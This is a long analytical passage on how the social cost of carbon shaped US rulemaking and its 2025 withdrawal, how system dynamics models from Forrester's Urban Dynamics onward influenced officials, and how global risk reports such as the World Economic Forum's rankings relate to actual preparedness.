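In April 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel economy standards for light trucks, a class that includes many SUVs and minivans. It tightened them to the point where further tightening would cost more than it gained. The agency put a money value on noise, congestion and crashes, but not on carbon dioxide, because it thought published estimates varied too widely. Eleven states, New York City, the District of Columbia and four public interest groups sued.

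A federal appeals court ruled for the petitioners in *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Fletcher, 2008), which replaced the court's 2007 opinion. The judges accepted that estimates varied but held that the value of reducing carbon emissions was "certainly not zero". The agency argued that it had assigned no value, rather than a value of zero, but the judges saw no difference. The agency's lawyer had conceded in court that the range of estimates began at $3 per ton of carbon.

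A National Academy of Sciences committee, whose work the agency used elsewhere in its analysis, had chosen a value of $50 per ton of carbon, or about $13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide. The agency confused the two units when it described a similar proposal. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculated that using the committee's value could raise the 2011 standard by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon, compared with a total planned increase of 1.5 since 2008.

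The fuel economy law neither required nor prohibited setting standards by weighing costs against benefits, but the agency had chosen to do so. The court ruled that it therefore couldn't leave out what Fletcher called the most significant benefit. The court did not say that agencies must always put a price on carbon. But presidents since Ronald Reagan had ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and White House guidance told them to use money values where possible. Economists who wanted officials to consider climate damage therefore didn't need a new treaty or ministry, because it could be added to a calculation agencies already did.

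A carbon value in such a calculation has all four parts of a policy lever. The agency must use it, it is stated as a sum of money per tonne, and the president's order provides the authority. If the analysis is poor, the White House regulatory office can send the rule back, and a court can strike it down.

At first each agency chose its own value for the social cost of carbon. Hahn and Ritz found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once used $68 and $40 a tonne, while the Department of Energy used $33 in one case and a range from $0 to $20 in several others. In 2009 the Obama administration set up a working group to agree on a common figure. The group ran three models, which gave averages of about $28, $30 and $6 at a 3% discount rate, and in 2010 it settled on their mean of $21.

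Later administrations kept changing the social cost of carbon. The figures for 2017 to 2023 come from Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024).

| Estimate | Value per tonne | Discount rate | Whose losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group, 2010 | $21 | 3% | Everyone's |
| First Trump administration, 2017–2020 | $1 to $7 | 3% to 7% | Americans' |
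| Biden administration, 2021 | $51 | 3% | Everyone's |
| EPA, 2023 | $190 | 2% | Everyone's |
| Second Trump administration, from 2025 | None | | |

Under the first Trump administration, a rule that avoided emissions at a cost of $30 a tonne would have failed a cost-benefit test that counted only climate benefits, but a year later it would have passed. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, President Biden told agencies in September 2023 to also consider estimates of the social cost of carbon in budgets, purchasing and penalties.

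### How often the number changed a decision

Weiss's distinction between instrumental and symbolic use applies here, because an agency can include the social cost of carbon in its calculation and still make the choice it would have made without it. Hahn and Ritz tested whether this happened by repeating the government's calculations without the social cost of carbon. They searched for every economically significant federal rule that used it between May 2008 and April 2013, and found 36 with enough information. These rules contained 53 policies. More than half set energy standards for products such as dishwashers and electric motors.

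Fifty of the policies had benefits greater than their costs, whether or not the value of carbon was included. The other three, which limited hazardous pollution from boilers and power plants, did not in either case, and EPA apparently approved them because the law required such limits. Including the value of carbon therefore never changed whether a policy was better than doing nothing. Even for the three rules whose stated purpose was to address climate change, the value of the fuel that drivers would save was enough to outweigh the costs.

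A value for carbon can still affect how strict a rule is. Suppose a mild standard for refrigerators costs $100 million, saves $160 million of electricity and avoids half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A strict one costs $150 million, saves $205 million and avoids a million tonnes. Without a value for carbon, the mild standard is better, with a net benefit of $60 million against $55 million. At $20 a tonne, the strict one is better, with a net benefit of $75 million against $70 million.

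Hahn and Ritz could compare alternatives for 43 policies. Including the value of carbon changed the top-ranked option in 12 of them (28%), and in six of those the agency chose the new top-ranked option. They then estimated how often the value of carbon changed the decision. Agencies picked the top-ranked option 58% of the time and, with an average of 4.7 options, each of the others had about an 11% chance. Moving to first place therefore raised an option's chances by 47 percentage points. Multiplying this by the 28% of cases in which the top-ranked option changed gives 13%, or about one decision in eight.

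This rough estimate is probably generous, because it assumes that agencies chose the top option because it ranked first, when they may have preferred it for other reasons. The researchers also looked for passages in which an agency said that the value of carbon had decided the matter, and found none. They couldn't observe rules that an agency proposed only because the number existed, but they doubt there were many.

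The government's estimates of fuel savings also affect the result. Some economists doubt that regulators should count these savings in full, because drivers who turn down a more efficient car may be getting something else they value. When Hahn and Ritz removed fuel savings from seven analyses of vehicle standards, the value of carbon became decisive in one.

The study's period also matters, because a finding based on dishwasher rules may not apply to newer rules whose benefits come mostly from slower warming. Carbon accounted for about 14% of the average policy's net benefit in the study, when agencies mostly used values near $20. EPA's 2023 figure is roughly seven times as high after inflation, which would make carbon more than half of the net benefit for a policy with that average share. EPA also wrote more rules whose main purpose was to slow warming. E&E News' *EPA floats sharply increased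 social cost of carbon* reported that the agency first published its new estimates alongside a proposal to limit methane from oil and gas, but kept them out of the main analysis. EPA used them in the final rule of December 2023, where slower warming made up most of the benefits.

For the years the study covers, the evidence only partly counts against the first explanation. Officials used a disputed model, so weakness alone doesn't keep a model out of government. But they may have tolerated its weaknesses because little depended on its results. Much of the early use of the social cost of carbon may have been symbolic. Hahn and Ritz suggest that it appealed to the White House partly because it gave the appearance of action on climate, and that Congress may have accepted it because it had little real effect.

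### The dispute over the models

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in 2013 that integrated assessment models were "close to useless" for policy. He said that modellers had made up their damage functions, chosen discount rates arbitrarily and left out the possibility of catastrophe, and that their precise-looking results gave a false impression of knowledge. Nordhaus, who had criticised Forrester's world model, built the best known of these models.

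The damage function in the earlier example assumed that warming of *T* degrees destroys 0.25% × *T*² of output. A different function, 0.125% × *T*³, also gives a loss of 1% at 2°C. But at 4°C the loss is 4% under the first function and 8% under the second, and at 6°C it is 9% and 27%. No modern economy has been through such warming, so we can't tell from experience which function is right, much as data from the years of growth can't confirm World3's later collapse. The choice even affects the value of a tonne today. At 2°C, the loss rises 50% faster with temperature under the second function, so the 54 cents a year become 81.

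Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz objected in 2021 that the models also neglect extreme risks, the unequal effects of warming and many market failures. They preferred to start from the temperature goal that governments had agreed on and find the carbon price that would meet it. In 2017 a commission they chaired put that price at $40 to $80 a tonne by 2020 and $50 to $100 by 2030.

Defenders replied that the models could be improved, and that a government without an estimate would in practice use zero. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock argued similarly in 2017. The same year, the National Academies recommended estimating population, climate, damages and discounting in separate modules, so that specialists could update each one. EPA followed the Academies' near-term recommendations in its 2023 estimate and used newer evidence on damage, including heat deaths and crop losses. EPA (2024) acknowledged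 in a presentation to Vermont officials that the estimate still omits many kinds of damage. Since most of the missing effects are probably harmful, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, at least for a given discount rate.

Pindyck's criticism was a reason to distrust the models, but he didn't conclude that the right value was zero. In 2019 he published a survey that asked experts how likely climate change was to cut world output by 20% or more, and how large a reduction in emissions would prevent such a loss. Their answers implied a value of $200 a tonne or more, or $80 to $100 among the most confident respondents once he had removed the outliers. The official figure at the time was much lower.

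Critics on the right objected to the size of the new estimate. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) pointed out that EPA projected less than a third of the emissions in the earlier baseline, yet found more than three times the damage per tonne. It criticized the agency for not showing how much each change contributed to the higher estimate.

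Lowering the discount rate, which gives future harm more weight, raised the estimate more than better science did. Cutting the rate from 3% to 2.5% raises the older estimate from $51 to $76. EPA's method gives $120 at 2.5% and $190 at 2%, according to Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. By a rough calculation, the lower rate therefore multiplied the estimate by about 2.4, and all the other changes together multiplied it by about 1.6. The decision to lower the rate had some support in evidence, because market interest rates had fallen since the government chose 3% in 2003, according to Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*.

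### Should the price come from damage or from a target?

A government that already has an emissions target can calculate a carbon price without a damage function. Suppose four measures would each avoid the same amount of emissions, at costs of $10, $40, $90 and $150 a tonne. If the target requires three of them, the government can meet it at the lowest cost by using the three cheapest, so the price is $90, the cost of the third. If the government tightens the target so that it needs all four, the price rises to $150. If cheaper batteries cut the cost of the third measure to $60, the price under the original target falls to $60. The price changes in both cases even though the damage from each tonne stays the same.

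Britain changed to this method in 2009. It had been using a value based on damage, which drew on Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change. The energy department replaced that with the estimated cost of meeting the country's targets, which had become law under the 2008 Climate Change Act. For emissions outside the EU's carbon market, the new value was £60 a tonne in 2020, with a range of £30 to £90. After Parliament adopted net zero, the government recalculated, and in 2021 the central value rose to £245.

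Noah Kaufman and colleagues proposed something similar for the United States in *Nature Climate Change* in 2020. They chose a date for reaching net zero and estimated prices only for the next decade or so, because technology costs in 2050 are so hard to predict. For net zero in 2050, they found prices of $34 to $64 a tonne in 2025 and $77 to $124 in 2030, depending mostly on oil prices and the country's other climate policies. These ranges are much narrower than the range of damage estimates, though partly because they took the target as given.

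In a 2021 *Science* article, Joseph Aldy and three colleagues, including Stock, argued against the change. A price based on a target doesn't measure the damage a rule prevents, so it can't show whether the rule, or the target, is worth the cost. They also thought such a price would be easier to overturn, because a new president could choose a different target.

Each side is right about a different task. A government with a binding target needs to know the cheapest way to meet it, which doesn't require knowing what a tonne does to harvests in 2200. A government that is still deciding how much to cut needs an estimate of damage, even a poor one. Comparing the two numbers can also show whether further cuts are worth their cost. In 2021, the official estimate of the damage from a tonne emitted in 2030 was about $62, which is below the prices that Kaufman and colleagues calculated. EPA's 2023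 estimate for the same year is $230, well above those prices. On the newer figure, the next steps towards net zero would prevent much more damage than they cost.

### Withdrawal in 2025

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Unleashing American Energy", that disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. In May his acting regulatory chief, Jeffrey Clark, told agencies to calculate the value of greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly required it, which he expected in "few to none" of their decisions. Clark (2025) justified this in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* by saying that the uncertainties were "too great". He listed eight, including the discount rate, future technology and whether human greenhouse gas emissions are changing the climate.

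The appeals court had rejected a similar argument in 2008. Clark anticipated this problem and told agencies what to do if an appeals court had ruled that a law required a money value. They were to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow a court's ruling in other cases. Friedman quotes Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped develop the government's estimate, as saying that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

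The administration cited the models' weakness as its reason, which gives some support to the first explanation. But the models that officials adopted in 2010 were no more certain. Several items on Clark's list, such as future growth and technology, also make it hard to predict what a rule will cost industry, yet he didn't tell agencies to stop estimating that. The order's declared purpose was to remove barriers to American energy production. A change in whose interests and beliefs shaped policy explains the withdrawal better than a change in the evidence does.

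The administration has since removed many of the rules the number applied to. In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address climate change. About two dozen states and many health and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. In September the agency also repealed most of its carbon standards for power plants, as Danish, Fleming and Schultz (2026) report in *EPA Rollback Puts Power Plant GHG Rules In Flux*.

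In decisions this large, the value assigned to carbon can affect whether a policy shows a net benefit. Resources' *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that, between 2026 and 2050, repealing the standards for cars and light trucks will cost consumers $170 billion, because they will spend more on fuel, and add $864 billion to manufacturers' profits. Their combined gain is $694 billion before counting pollution. Without discounting later emissions, it would take about 3.7 billion extra tonnes of carbon dioxide to cancel that gain at $190 a tonne, and 13.6 billion at $51. If carbon is valued at zero, no amount of emissions would cancel it.

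Outside the U.S. federal government, some officials still have a legal reason to use a social cost of carbon. A 2019 Colorado law required the state's utility regulator to count at least $46 per short ton when it reviews electricity plans, and a 2023 Minnesota law directed that state's regulator to use EPA's draft estimates. Pope (2026) reports in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* that the Virginia governor's new energy plan includes language on the social cost of carbon. In 2023, Canada's environment department adopted values based on EPA's draft.

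Federal agencies adopted the social cost of carbon quickly, partly because they had to weigh costs and benefits. But most of that duty came from presidential orders and guidance, which a later president can change just as quickly. State legislatures put their requirements in statutes, which are harder to remove. A future president could restore a federal value with a single order, as Biden did in 2021. Restoring the vehicle and power plant rules would take years and, if the courts accept EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, would probably require a new law from Congress.

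## Do officials use system models? System dynamics in government since Urban Dynamics

Cost-benefit rules led American agencies to use the social cost of carbon, but no rule requires officials to use system dynamics, the method behind World3, so its modellers have had to persuade them one client at a time. If the models were just too weak to act on, the better ones should have had more influence. Many modellers came to believe that a model's influence depends less on its quality than on whether its intended users help to build it.

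### Forrester's model of a city

In 1968 John Collins, who had been mayor of Boston for eight years, took a visiting post at MIT, in the office next to Forrester's. Forrester recalls in *The beginning of system dynamics* that he proposed a joint study and asked for advisers who had struggled with urban problems first-hand. Collins replied, "They'll be here on Wednesday afternoon." Forrester's book *Urban Dynamics* (1969) came out of the weekly meetings that followed.

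The model has nine stocks, three each for businesses, housing and people. *A Systemic Shift*, a history of the model and its diagrams, describes how new enterprises mature and then decline, and how expensive housing ages into housing for workers and finally for the "underemployed". Forrester used this term for people without jobs or in unskilled and marginal work.

In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) argued that too much cheap housing harms a poor district in two ways: it takes up land that employers could use, and it attracts people who need jobs. In a made-up city, 40 blocks of businesses employ 300 people each, and 60 blocks of cheap housing are home to 200 workers each, so there are 12,000 jobs for 12,000 workers. If the city replaces five blocks of businesses with cheap housing, it loses 1,500 jobs and gains 1,000 workers.

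| | Nobody moves in | 1,000 workers move in |
|---|---|---|
| Housing replaces businesses | 12.5% unemployed | 19.2% unemployed |
| Housing goes on land nobody was using | 0% unemployed | 7.7% unemployed |

Forrester argued that people move to a city without enough jobs because they compare places as a whole. If housing is cheap, they keep coming until something else gets bad enough to cancel out that advantage. By the same logic, almost any local improvement draws in newcomers until conditions worsen again.

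Forrester tested four programmes: providing jobs (in government or by busing people to the suburbs), training, federal aid and low-cost housing. In the model they ranged from useless to harmful, and housing was the worst. He recommended demolishing some slum housing and encouraging new businesses instead.

The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer From the Computer* (1971) reports that John Kain of Harvard thought Forrester overstated how strongly housing attracts migrants. In the made-up city, that assumption accounts for all of the unemployment when the housing is built on unused land, and about a third of it otherwise. Gregory Ingram complained that Forrester never gave explicit criteria for judging a programme.

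The model also had no suburbs. If a city demolishes five blocks of housing, up to 1,000 workers disappear from its unemployment figures, but they still have to live somewhere. Forrester himself said that a programme for a city succeeds only if it eventually raises the quality of life in the whole country, which a model of one city can't test.

*A Systemic Shift* adds that Forrester gave no source for his normal slum demolition rate of 2% a year, and that his model demolished only the poorest group's housing. Some staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) were uneasy about applying the model to neighbourhoods where most residents were people of colour. Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"* supports the general approach but points out that Forrester called *Urban Dynamics* a beginning and still drew firm conclusions from it.

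### One theory, five clients

Louis Edward Alfeld directed MIT's urban dynamics programme from 1970 to 1975, and his *Urban dynamics* later described five attempts to apply the theory. The attempts are useful to compare because the basic theory stayed much the same while the clients differed. But Alfeld was assessing his own work, and he regretted that the world had neglected it.

HUD paid $210,000 to have the model validated and applied to Lowell, a declining mill town in Massachusetts with 12% unemployment. An advisory committee of urban experts rejected any relationship in the model that wasn't supported by published data or literature, which ruled out nearly all of them. Alfeld says the members had no time to learn the method and couldn't run the model themselves. When the modellers asked them to propose alternative hypotheses, HUD replied that a weak hypothesis wasn't right just because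 no one had corrected it. That was a reasonable position for a funder asked to validate a model.

Lowell's leaders were more interested. According to the theory, the city should save land for employers, so when a company offered the school board an empty factory at a bargain price, the board turned it down. Six months later the computer company Wang bought the building and brought 1,000 jobs.

Alfeld concedes that nobody could separate the model's effect from everything else happening in the town, but adds, "We who worked there know that it did." *A Systemic Shift* calls the Lowell application rather unsuccessful. Shortly before HUD awarded the money, protests had led the city council to reject a plan to clear slum housing for a highway and shops. Some residents suspected that the modellers had come to revive the plan. So Lowell seems to have taken the advice about industrial land but not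 to have taken up the demolition of homes.

In Boston, the team wrote critiques of the city's ten-year plan and discussed them with officials and business leaders over lunch. The planners defended their plan. Alfeld blamed himself for attacking the whole plan at once and offering nothing that a politician could use in the short term.

Concord, a wealthy suburb, is his clearest success. Residents met every two weeks to work through small models of what attracts people to a town. The models showed that Concord couldn't both stay small and keep housing affordable. The town bought building plots along scenic roads and limited its utility network, and its population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500 in twenty years. A house that cost $42,500 in 1970 was worth over $300,000 in 1990.

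But Alfeld says the group consisted of conservationists who wanted a tool to stop growth. They already had their goal, so their use of the models may have been partly symbolic, though the models may still have helped them choose how to reach it.

Alfeld became Marlborough's planning director and never mentioned urban dynamics or modelling. He says his plan followed the theory closely and that every citizens' group endorsed it. A search for citations would miss this case. It is hard to know how much the theory contributed, since he now had a department, a budget and the power to propose a plan.

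The last client was a subsidiary of the conglomerate ITT, which was building a new town at Palm Coast in Florida. It wanted to convince state officials that houses would become affordable as they aged, without a yearly quota of cheap ones. Its planners learned the method and used it for nearly a decade, most intensively before permit hearings. They also used it in an argument with the sales staff, who wanted to sell mainly to retirees.

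The model had more influence where people learned to work with it. In those places it also supported something the client wanted, so the five cases can't show which of the two mattered. Forrester's experience with companies is some evidence that involvement matters. When his team studied a firm, built a model elsewhere and returned with advice, managers usually agreed with the advice and then went back to their old habits.

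### Lee's requiem for large models

Douglass Lee blamed the models. In "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973), he argued that the big computer models of American cities had achieved almost none of their goals, and he listed seven faults. The models tried to do too much at once, yet were too coarse for the decisions planners faced. They needed enormous amounts of data, often behaved differently from what their builders claimed, and were too complicated for users to understand. They also suffered from computing errors and cost too much. San Francisco spent $500,000 on one model, then abandoned it, largely because of the cost.

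HUD had funded that model and another in Pittsburgh. Garry Brewer examined both in a book. DeLeon (1973) recommended the book to politicians, bureaucrats and consultants in *Problems in Urban Modeling*.

Correcting one of the faults Lee identified can make another worse. A model that tracks moves between 10 neighbourhoods has 90 possible flows, since people can move from each to any of the other nine. With 100 neighbourhoods it has 9,900. The larger model might help a planner with a particular street, but it needs much more data, and few people will be able to follow its results. Forrester's model needed less data because it was coarse, and Alfeld admits that officials couldn't use it to decide which street to repave or whether to grant a zoning variance.

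Lee advised modellers to start from a specific policy problem and keep the model simple enough for its users to understand. This makes quality and involvement hard to separate, because a model its users can't follow serves them poorly even if its forecasts are accurate. Two decades later, urban models had much better theory behind them and several were in practical use, but most planners still couldn't work with them.

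### Models with a client in government

From the late 1970s to the early 1990s, the US Department of Energy used a system dynamics model called FOSSIL2 to make projections for its national energy plans and to study policies such as price deregulation. The model descended from a series of energy models that Roger Naill, who had worked on *The Limits to Growth*, developed at Dartmouth College. The department's own analysts could change an assumption and run the model again. This is good evidence that the department used the model regularly, but weak evidence that the model influenced decisions. Presidents Carter and Reagan both removed controls on oil prices, for example, but each had political and economic reasons that didn't depend on FOSSIL2.

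The decision about polio was better defined. By 2006 the campaign to eradicate the disease had missed its deadline, and some specialists proposed settling for control, meaning keeping cases low indefinitely. Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens answered them in *The Lancet* in 2007 with a model in which funders cut back when cases become rare, because vaccination then looks expensive for each case it prevents. The virus returns, and funders have to spend more again.

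Control can also cost more than eradication in the long run, even if it costs less each year. Suppose eradication costs $1 billion a year for five years and nothing afterwards, while control costs $300 million a year indefinitely. After about 17 years, control has cost more. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens found that control would lead to more cases or higher costs than eradication.

The modellers presented the work at a meeting of the World Health Organization and its partners in February 2007, and the partners recommitted to polio eradication. The model addressed the exact choice that the decision-makers at the meeting faced. But the organisation and its donors had already spent billions on eradication and wanted to continue, and the best account of the model's influence comes from the modellers themselves. Their comparison also depended on eradication being achievable, and wild polio was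 still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. So the model could have influenced the decision and still been too optimistic.

C-ROADS is a climate simulator from the non-profit Climate Interactive, MIT and the firm Ventana Systems. It adds up countries' emissions pledges and calculates the resulting warming in about a second, while the largest climate models take weeks. Its developers reported in 2012 that American negotiators used it around the 2009 Copenhagen conference. It showed how far the pledges fell short, but no government is known to have raised its pledge because of the result. A sister program, En-ROADS, lets users try policies such as a carbon price, and its makers have run sessions for members of Congress.

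Researchers have studied the effect of C-ROADS on people more closely than its effect on policy. Rooney-Varga and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,042 participants in a role-playing game who negotiated emissions cuts and tested them in the simulator. Afterwards, 81% were more motivated to act on climate change. The study had no comparison group, and motivation right after a game may not last.

Gerald Barney, who had led *Global 2000*, later founded the Millennium Institute, which adapts a national planning model to individual countries. The model links the economy to health, education and the environment, and the institute trains officials in planning ministries to run it. Kenya's government worked with the institute on a version that covers adaptation to climate change. Most accounts of the results come from the institute and its partners. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they could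 compare a draft plan written before officials saw the model with the budget that followed.

### The obesity map

In 2007 the British government's Foresight programme, which studies long-term problems, published a map of the causes of obesity. Experts drew it with 108 variables, from food prices to stress, and some 300 arrows between them. Ministers cited the project in an obesity strategy the following year. The map showed that no single measure would be enough, but it had no equations that officials could use to estimate what any measure would achieve.

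Theis and White (2021) later examined 689 policies in the 14 obesity strategies that governments published for England between 1992 and 2020. Most relied on individuals to change their own behaviour. The researchers also checked the policies against seven criteria they considered necessary for implementation, such as a responsible agent, a timescale and a budget. Only 8% met all seven, and 29% met none. The study includes policies from the fifteen years before the map and doesn't test the map's influence. Still, it shows that a government can commission and praise a systems account of a problem and keep producing policies that rely on individuals to change.

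Britain's tax on sugary soft drinks, in force since 2018, has all four parts of a policy lever. Importers and manufacturers pay a set rate per litre, which rises with sugar content, and the tax authority enforces it. Many companies cut the sugar in their drinks before the tax took effect. It deals with only a few of the map's 108 variables, and the government could design it without the map.

### Building a model with the people who decide

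In group model building, decision-makers build the model themselves with a facilitator. They sketch how the problem has changed over time, name its causes and draw the feedback loops that connect them. In some projects, a modeller then turns the drawing into equations, which the group uses to test policies.

Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom reviewed 107 cases of modelling projects done with groups in 2002. Most reports were favourable. Participants said they had learned about the problem and agreed more with one another, and some groups put their conclusions into practice. But much of the evidence was the modellers' own impressions or participants' questionnaire answers, and few cases had a comparison group. Modellers also have little reason to publish a project that failed.

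In a 2016 review, Scott, Cavana and Cameron found at least 45 studies with quantitative measures, some of them controlled experiments. They found some evidence that the method improves communication and consensus more than ordinary facilitation does. Nobody had compared it with other structured problem-solving methods, and the reviewers called for more objective measures than surveys. Consensus is also a doubtful measure of success, since a group can agree on a bad policy.

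An Australian trial also measured health. Allender and colleagues randomly divided ten communities in the state of Victoria into two groups. In one group, local leaders and residents mapped the causes of childhood obesity and chose their own actions. Overweight and obesity among children in those communities fell in the first two years and then rose again, which shows why a follow-up of a few months isn't enough. The communities also received training and attention, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the modelling.

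### A trial that could separate quality from involvement

A decisive trial would independently vary the model's quality and whether officials help build it. Researchers could recruit local councils facing the same choice, such as how to reduce homelessness, and randomly assign each to one of four groups. Half the councils would get a model calibrated to local data and tested against past trends, and half would get a generic model with its limits clearly stated. Within each half, some councils would help build their model, while others would receive it as a finished report. The councils that received a report would spend as many hours in ordinary facilitated meetings as the others spent building models, so that extra attention couldn't explain a difference.

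Before the trial, officials would record which measures they favoured. Otherwise, a group like Concord's, which had agreed from the start, would look as if the model had persuaded it. The main outcome would be whether, within two years, a council had adopted the measures its model supported. People who didn't know which group the council was in would judge this from its votes and budgets.

If involvement raises the share of councils adopting those measures from 30% to 50%, researchers would need about 90 councils with involvement and 90 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same 180 councils could test the effect of calibration, provided the two effects don't depend on each other. England has only about 150 upper-tier councils, so the trial would probably need more than one country.

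If councils followed calibrated models much more often than generic ones, that would support the first explanation. If helping to build a model made officials more likely to follow it, and calibration didn't, modellers would know how to get their work used. But officials would have a new reason for caution, because they would be as likely to follow a poor model they had helped build as a good one. Researchers should therefore return after five years to check whether the measures had worked.

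## Do warnings about interconnected risks change preparations? Global risk reports

A global risk report surveys dozens of dangers and leaves readers to work out which decisions it affects, whereas officials who help to build a model start from a decision they have to make. If these reports have changed what governments aim for, as the fourth explanation suggests, the change should be visible in stockpiles, emergency plans and the staff who maintain them.

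### How the World Economic Forum ranks risks

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) is the twenty-first edition of the best-known of these reports. The Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, surveyed its network in August and September 2025 and used 1,302 of the 1,564 responses. From a list of 33 risks, respondents chose the one most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. They also scored each risk's likely severity over two and ten years on a scale from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score.

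| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and similar measures) | 1 | 19 |
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |

Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places in the two-year ranking. Every environmental risk got a lower two-year score than the year before, although five were in the top ten for the next decade. Half the respondents expected the next two years to be turbulent or stormy, and 57% expected the same of the next ten.

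An average score can obscure a risk that some respondents consider catastrophic. Suppose everyone gives a recession a 4, while 80% of people give an engineered pandemic a 3 and 20% give it a 7, the highest possible score. The pandemic averages 3.8 and ranks below the recession. The ranking also leaves out what it would cost to prepare for each risk and how much preparation would help, so a finance ministry can't use it as a list of priorities.

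The answers depend on who is asked. Business people made up 38% of the sample, and 56% of respondents lived in Europe or Northern America. In a separate survey of 11,000 executives about their own countries, those in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Pakistan most often named a lack of jobs or economic opportunity, which is only 13th in the global two-year ranking.

### What the map of links can show

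The Forum also publishes a map of how risks trigger one another. Each respondent saw ten risks drawn at random and, for each one, chose up to five other risks it would be likely to cause. The survey had 934 respondents, so about 283 considered any one risk. The map shows a link only if at least a quarter of those people, or roughly 70, named it. Inequality had the most connections for the second year running, followed closely by economic downturn.

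A map like this can show a health ministry that many people expect health problems to spread to other areas. But a thick line means that many people named the link, not that the effect is large, fast or probable. Nearly everyone may know that floods close roads, while only a few engineers know that a country's power grid depends on one foreign supplier of transformers. The map would then show the link between floods and roads but omit the grid's dependence on that supplier, which could do more damage.

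Respondents could name only risks that make other risks more likely. The map therefore has no balancing loops, such as people pumping less when a groundwater basin runs low. It also has no equations, so researchers can't run it and compare the result with later events, as they have done with World3.

The survey comes closest to action with a question about which of nine approaches, such as national regulation, global treaties or public awareness, has the most potential. Respondents could pick "national and local regulations" for a risk without naming a regulator or a rule. The Forum writes that the future depends on "the decisions we make today as a global community" but doesn't say who should make which decision.

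### Reports for governments

In 2003 the OECD published *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century*, on threats to the systems a society depends on, such as health services, transport and telecommunications. The OECD then reviewed how particular governments handled particular dangers, including floods and earthquakes in Japan and information security in Norway. In 2014 its members adopted a recommendation that each government assess its major risks and decide who leads on them. The recommendation isn't binding, but it is addressed to the governments that would carry it out.

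The UN's disaster office publishes a *Global Assessment Report*, usually every two years, and tracks progress under the Sendai Framework, a voluntary agreement on disasters that governments adopted in 2015. Since then, the number of countries with a national strategy for reducing disaster risk has more than doubled. That is a real change in what governments do, though a country can adopt a strategy without carrying it out.

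For its *UN Global Risk Report*, the United Nations asked a more useful question than the Forum does. It surveyed more than 1,100 people in over 130 countries on how important each risk is and how well international institutions have prepared for it. According to the International Environment Forum's *UN Global Risk Report 2024* (2025), respondents rated eleven risks as both very important and poorly prepared for, and false and misleading information stood out among them.

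But these are opinions about preparedness, which can be badly wrong. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an expert assessment of 195 countries, ranked the United States and Britain as the two best prepared for an epidemic.

### Why connections might matter more than any one risk

Dirk Helbing's "Globally Networked Risks and How to Respond" (*Nature*, 2013) made the scientific case for studying how risks are linked. Helbing, a physicist who studies social systems, argued that finance, trade, energy and communications are so tightly connected that a small failure can spread through all of them, even without an unusual outside shock.

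A simple calculation shows why. If each failure causes *R* further failures on average, and *R* is below 1, one initial failure leads to a total of

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

failures. When *R* is 0.5 the total is 2, and when *R* is 0.9 it is 10. Cutting *R* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the damage to 5, without making the first failure any less likely. If *R* reaches 1, nothing in the calculation stops the spread.

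Helbing therefore advised redesigning systems to include the equivalent of firebreaks. Bank regulators have done this. International standards agreed after the 2008 financial crisis generally limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower or group of connected borrowers to 25% of its core capital. The rule sets a specific limit for banks, and a supervisor can punish a bank that exceeds it. No comparable supervisor oversees the links between food, energy and debt.

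The Forum and many researchers now use "polycrisis" for crises that worsen one another. In "Global Polycrisis" (2024), Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues distinguish crises that share an underlying stress, crises that set off others in a chain, and crises that feed back on each other. In 2022, for example, the war in Ukraine raised the price of gas and so of fertiliser, which made food more expensive. Central banks raised interest rates to slow inflation, and poor countries then had to pay more on their debts just as their food imports cost more.

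Critics such as the political scientist Daniel Drezner doubt that crises usually combine so badly. China's lockdowns in 2022 reduced its demand for oil while the war was disrupting supply. Connections can also absorb a shock, since a country with a failed harvest can import grain. A survey that records only harmful links cannot show how often crises offset each other.

### Pandemic warnings before 2020

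Covid-19 provides a test, because many people had warned of a pandemic. The Forum discussed the risk of one in its first report in 2006. In January 2020, it ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. A year later, it ranked them first for impact. They now rank 27th, which suggests that respondents judge risks partly by what has been in the news.

The clearest warning came in September 2019 from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up the year before. Its report, *A World at Risk*, warned that a fast-moving respiratory pandemic was a real threat and could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy almost 5% of the world economy. The report listed seven actions, most of them for heads of government, donors or UN bodies, with indicators of progress for September 2020, but the board had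 no authority to require any of them.

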